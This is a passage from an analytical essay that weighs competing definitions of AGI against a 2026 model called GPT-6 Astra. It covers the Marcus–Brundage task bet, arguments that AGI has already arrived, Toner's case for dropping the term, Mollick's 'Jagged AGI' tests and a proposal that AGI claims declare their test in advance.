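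Gary Marcus, the critic of language models who co-wrote the definition behind the AGI score, responded on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 games, since he had argued for such methods for nearly a decade. He wanted to know how robust this ability was, and suspected that Astra would do best where answers are easy to verify and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was much harsher about Huang's announcement. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

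At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bet about ten very different tasks and proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Roytburg mentions three of them: writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus said in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, and that he hoped someone would try them with Astra.

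Of the three tasks, Astra probably has its best chance at the video game, because it has learned the small grid games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. But a commercial game can involve fast reactions, hours of play and a three-dimensional world, so success at the grid games wouldn't guarantee success there. The screenplay is a strange requirement for human-level intelligence, because hardly any human could meet it. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence.

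A system that completed eight such tasks would therefore have a strong claim to general intelligence, but one that completed none might still be as capable as most adults. The ARC games are more useful than the bet for ruling systems out.

Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write one definition and then shifting the debate to ten harder tasks. The dates don't support this, because Marcus made the bet before he and his co-authors published the definition. But he does now have two standards of very different difficulty, and a system could plausibly meet the easier one while failing the other.

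### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI arrived well before Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that it was already here. Their main argument is that no person is good at everything. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at languages and unable to draw, but nobody concludes that the physicist lacks general intelligence. If a person can have general intelligence without perfection or complete breadth, it would be inconsistent to require them of a machine.

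By a rough estimate, only one adult in eleven is above the median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. It would be strange to define general intelligence in a way that required this and so excluded the other ten adults.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task sounds narrow. Agüera y Arcas therefore thinks that mastering language makes an unlimited range of other tasks possible. He acknowledges that people work differently, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics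 or play chess.

Todd's argument amounts to a reply to the *Nature* comment, though he didn't write it as one and wrote it before Astra's release. He accepts that AI beats most people at many things, but compares it with the skilled people employers hire. He also points out that the systems of early 2026 were worse than *almost all* humans at some tasks, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or learning from experience over more than about a week. The physicist's gaps are different, because plenty of other people can't draw either and the physicist could take lessons.

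Some of Todd's examples are already outdated. He said that AI often failed at simple web navigation, but Astra now operates browsers and desktop programs well enough that OpenAI markets this as its main strength. His example of long-term learning has held up better, because nobody appears to have shown that Astra carries what it learns in one job over to the next.

Chen and colleagues' argument succeeds against any definition of AGI that requires perfection, and it makes the 100 percent pass mark for the AGI score look too strict. It is weaker against definitions that require a minimum of ordinary competence, because most people meet that minimum. How much the minimum matters depends on what the term "AGI" is used for. Someone who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury may still reason brilliantly, and most of us would call that person intelligent, but we wouldn't put them in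 charge of a six-month project without a lot of help. The case for early AGI is therefore more convincing as a claim about intelligence than as a claim about what machines can take over from people.

Ben Goertzel has used Astra and is not persuaded that it is AGI. He told Musser that it worked faster than he does but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one expert's impression, and it sets a high standard, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would meet nearly any definition of AGI. But his remark doesn't establish how much of his work Astra can do. Yann LeCun's objection that nothing is truly general doesn't help settle the question, because it applies to people too.

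### Applying the definitions to Astra

The table applies each definition to Astra as OpenAI sells it, leaving out the company's internal models. "Untested" means nobody appears to have published a result that covers the whole requirement.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Many abilities beyond those directly trained | Works in mathematics, office software and unfamiliar games | Met |
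| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence, without perfection or full breadth | The same | Met |
| Gubrud | Able to replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation | Matches the freelancer on only about 21% of Remote Labor Index projects | Not met |
| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work | The same | Not met |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve unforeseen problems | Learned new games, but no agreed test of self-understanding | Untested |
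| Legg and Hutter | No threshold, only a score over all computable environments | Nobody can compute the score | Untested |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on one kind of game, depending on the harness | Untested |
| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | At least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Excellent at mathematics, but no rating across most tasks | Untested |
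| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AGI score of 100% | No full score, and doubts about long-term memory | Untested |
| Burnell and colleagues | At least the human median in all ten faculties, as a minimum | No full profile | Untested |
| 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft | Able to earn about $100 billion in total profit | No published forecast | Untested |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Able to build a company worth $1 billion | No reported example | Untested |
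| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten set tasks | No reported successes | Untested |

The table omits the jaggedness index, the general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index because they describe or rank systems without setting a threshold for AGI.

Astra meets the two definitions that count breadth and tolerate serious weaknesses, but fails the two that require it to take over a large share of human work. One of the definitions it fails, the Charter's, doesn't limit valuable work to writing documents from complete instructions, so success on self-contained office tasks wouldn't be enough to meet it. Astra would presumably do well on such tasks, since GPT-5.4 had already won or tied most of its GDPval comparisons. But the Charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", and winning a comparison doesn't establish that a system can manage the whole job.

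Some of the "untested" verdicts are less certain than others. Astra would probably fall short of a full AGI score, because any remaining gap in long-term memory would disqualify it. The ARC Prize Foundation's verdict would change to "not met" if we accept its view that an AGI should solve the games even with the Standard harness. Astra may or may not reach the level of Competent AGI, depending on which tasks are listed and how many count as "most".

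Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until an AI does it. Even a success might be ambiguous, because companies also become valuable through luck and fashion, and a human founder who gave the AI a good idea and contacts would deserve part of the credit.

### Whether to keep the word

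Toner argues that the term AGI has become worse than unhelpful, because people who use it can believe they are discussing the same thing when they aren't. One person may mean an existing chatbot with access to tools, another may mean an AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third may mean a machine with a conscious, humanlike mind.

She thinks this did little harm while progress seemed likely to be smooth. If AI had advanced from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the common definitions at about the same time. When progress is jagged, a system meets them at different times. Suppose one definition requires a score of 80 in mathematics, another requires 80 in vision, and a third requires 80 in long-term memory. If all three abilities start at zero and rise by 10 points a year, a system meets every definition in year 8. If they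 rise by 20, 10 and 5 points a year, it meets the definitions in years 4, 8 and 16. During the twelve years between the first and the last, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

If AI had improved at the same rate across all abilities, people could still have disagreed about whether AGI means matching the median adult or the best expert. Uneven progress adds disagreements about which abilities matter most, and these can last much longer.

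Toner compares AGI to a cloud. From far away it is a useful landmark, but someone inside it can't use it to navigate. She thinks AI entered the cloud in 2022 with the first version of ChatGPT, which was general in a way no earlier system had been but below human level in most respects. She suggests people name the specific change they have in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. For abilities far beyond today's, she would accept "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but still far enough away to serve as a landmark.

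Some of her substitutes are more precise than others. Outsiders could check whether a laboratory's research continued at the same pace without its human researchers, but using "as adaptable as a person" would restart most of the arguments about the ARC tests. Todd also favors specific milestones, but sees a reason to reserve the word AGI for something stronger than current systems. If people hear that AGI is already here and see little change in their lives, he expects them to conclude that AGI was never a big deal and to be unprepared when much more capable systems arrive.

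Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) go further than Toner and propose that researchers stop treating AGI as the goal of their field. One reason to agree is that a laboratory deciding whether to spend money on better memory or better mathematics can't tell which would bring it closer to AGI without first picking a definition. But medicine has made progress for centuries without an exact definition of health. Goertzel recalls that before the term existed, people who talked about building thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase". A vague shared goal gave those researchers a common cause, although a field that attracts trillions of dollars no longer needs that encouragement.

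Irving defends the idea of AGI by comparing its pursuit to driving toward a region with vague borders. In the comparison, a family is driving from Florida to the Rocky Mountains, and for the first thousand miles everyone agrees that they haven't arrived. In the foothills they start to argue, and the arguments get worse the closer they come. Their disagreement doesn't show that the Rocky Mountains don't exist or that it was pointless to head for them.

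This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the disputes prove that AGI was always an empty idea. Toner doesn't think so, and her cloud comparison is nearly the same. The two differ mainly over what to do on arrival, and there her view is stronger, because "we're going to the Rockies" stops being useful directions once the car is in the foothills. The Rockies comparison also leaves out jaggedness. Astra is deep inside the region in mathematics but may still be outside it in long-term memory, so further progress in mathematics won't settle whether it is AGI in the way that driving a little farther will settle whether the car has reached the Rockies.

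### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released two months after Astra, against a limited definition of AGI that requires a system to match most experts in most of the mental work people do on computers. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Mollick concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, a qualified form he calls "Jagged AGI".

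One of his experiments resembles a small version of Fridman's question. He told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which water and park projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester.

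Mollick stopped the experiment before any customers could pay, because he was afraid the business would charge them for something poor. Some of the systems Fable needed didn't exist yet, though it had treated them as easy to set up. He thought an AI that could consistently run a business on its own was probably still some way off. This is an expert's guess, since he never let Fable try, but it makes Huang's claim in March about a billion-dollar company look premature.

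"Jagged AGI" describes both the breadth of a system's abilities and the gaps in them, but it is less useful for marking progress. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick applying the same label in April 2025 to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were far weaker than Fable. At the time, he meant systems that were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that experts often had to work out where to trust them. By November 2026, the remaining gaps were mostly in taste and judgment. Because the label fits both generations, users can't tell from it which kind of gap to expect.

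### Declaring the test first

In June 2026, three months before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones proposed that anyone who claims to have reached AGI should first declare the definition, the comparison group and the test. His reason is that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out choices that largely determine whether a system qualifies: which humans, which tasks, and what help or effort each side may use.

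Aguilera Briones doesn't expect better evidence to end the dispute by itself. He argues that "intelligence" is at least partly what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested concept". People go on disputing such concepts, which include justice and art, because they use the words to praise as well as describe. People who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about which of its achievements deserve to be called intelligent.

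His framework has two parts. One scores a definition on five criteria for how well it would work as a public standard. The other is an audit of who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the definition. A commercial interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard even if the definition is correct, for the same reason that people would distrust a safety rule written by the company it regulates.

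Aguilera Briones tried the framework on a simplified claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a scheme of capabilities, human psychological tests or efficient learning, and he couldn't judge it under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so other people's scores might differ. The results don't apply to Astra because his sources date from 2024 and 2025.

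Brockman's claim fails at the first step because he declared none of the three things. The last column below gives an illustrative version of the claim that others could check. OpenAI has not proposed this version.

| What to declare | What Brockman said | A version that others could check |
|---|---|---|
| System | The previous model, Astra or the next one | Astra, as customers can buy it |
| Definition | A "gray, fuzzy thing" | Outperforms people at most paid work done on a computer |
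| Comparison group | None | Experienced professionals in each occupation |
| Test | None, and users may decide | Wins more than half of blind comparisons, without human help, in occupations that earn more than half of all pay for such work |

The main advantage of this version over the original is that it could be shown to be false. Critics could still call it too easy, because it omits physical work and would allow Astra to fail completely in some occupations. But they would be disputing a stated standard, which nobody could quietly change after seeing the results.

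The audit raises further problems. Brockman helps run the company that would benefit if Astra were judged to be AGI, and no independent body was in a position to certify that it is. ARC Prize did test Astra independently, but only on its own games, and it declined to treat the result as proof of AGI. OpenAI can also change its standard at any time. It already uses both the Charter's definition and the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", and Astra might satisfy one before the other.

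The rule should apply equally to people who deny that AGI has arrived. Marcus and Brundage come closer to following it than Brockman does, because they chose their tasks and pass mark almost two years before Astra appeared. They would still need to settle who judges whether a screenplay is Oscar-caliber, and whether one system must complete all eight tasks or several systems may share them.
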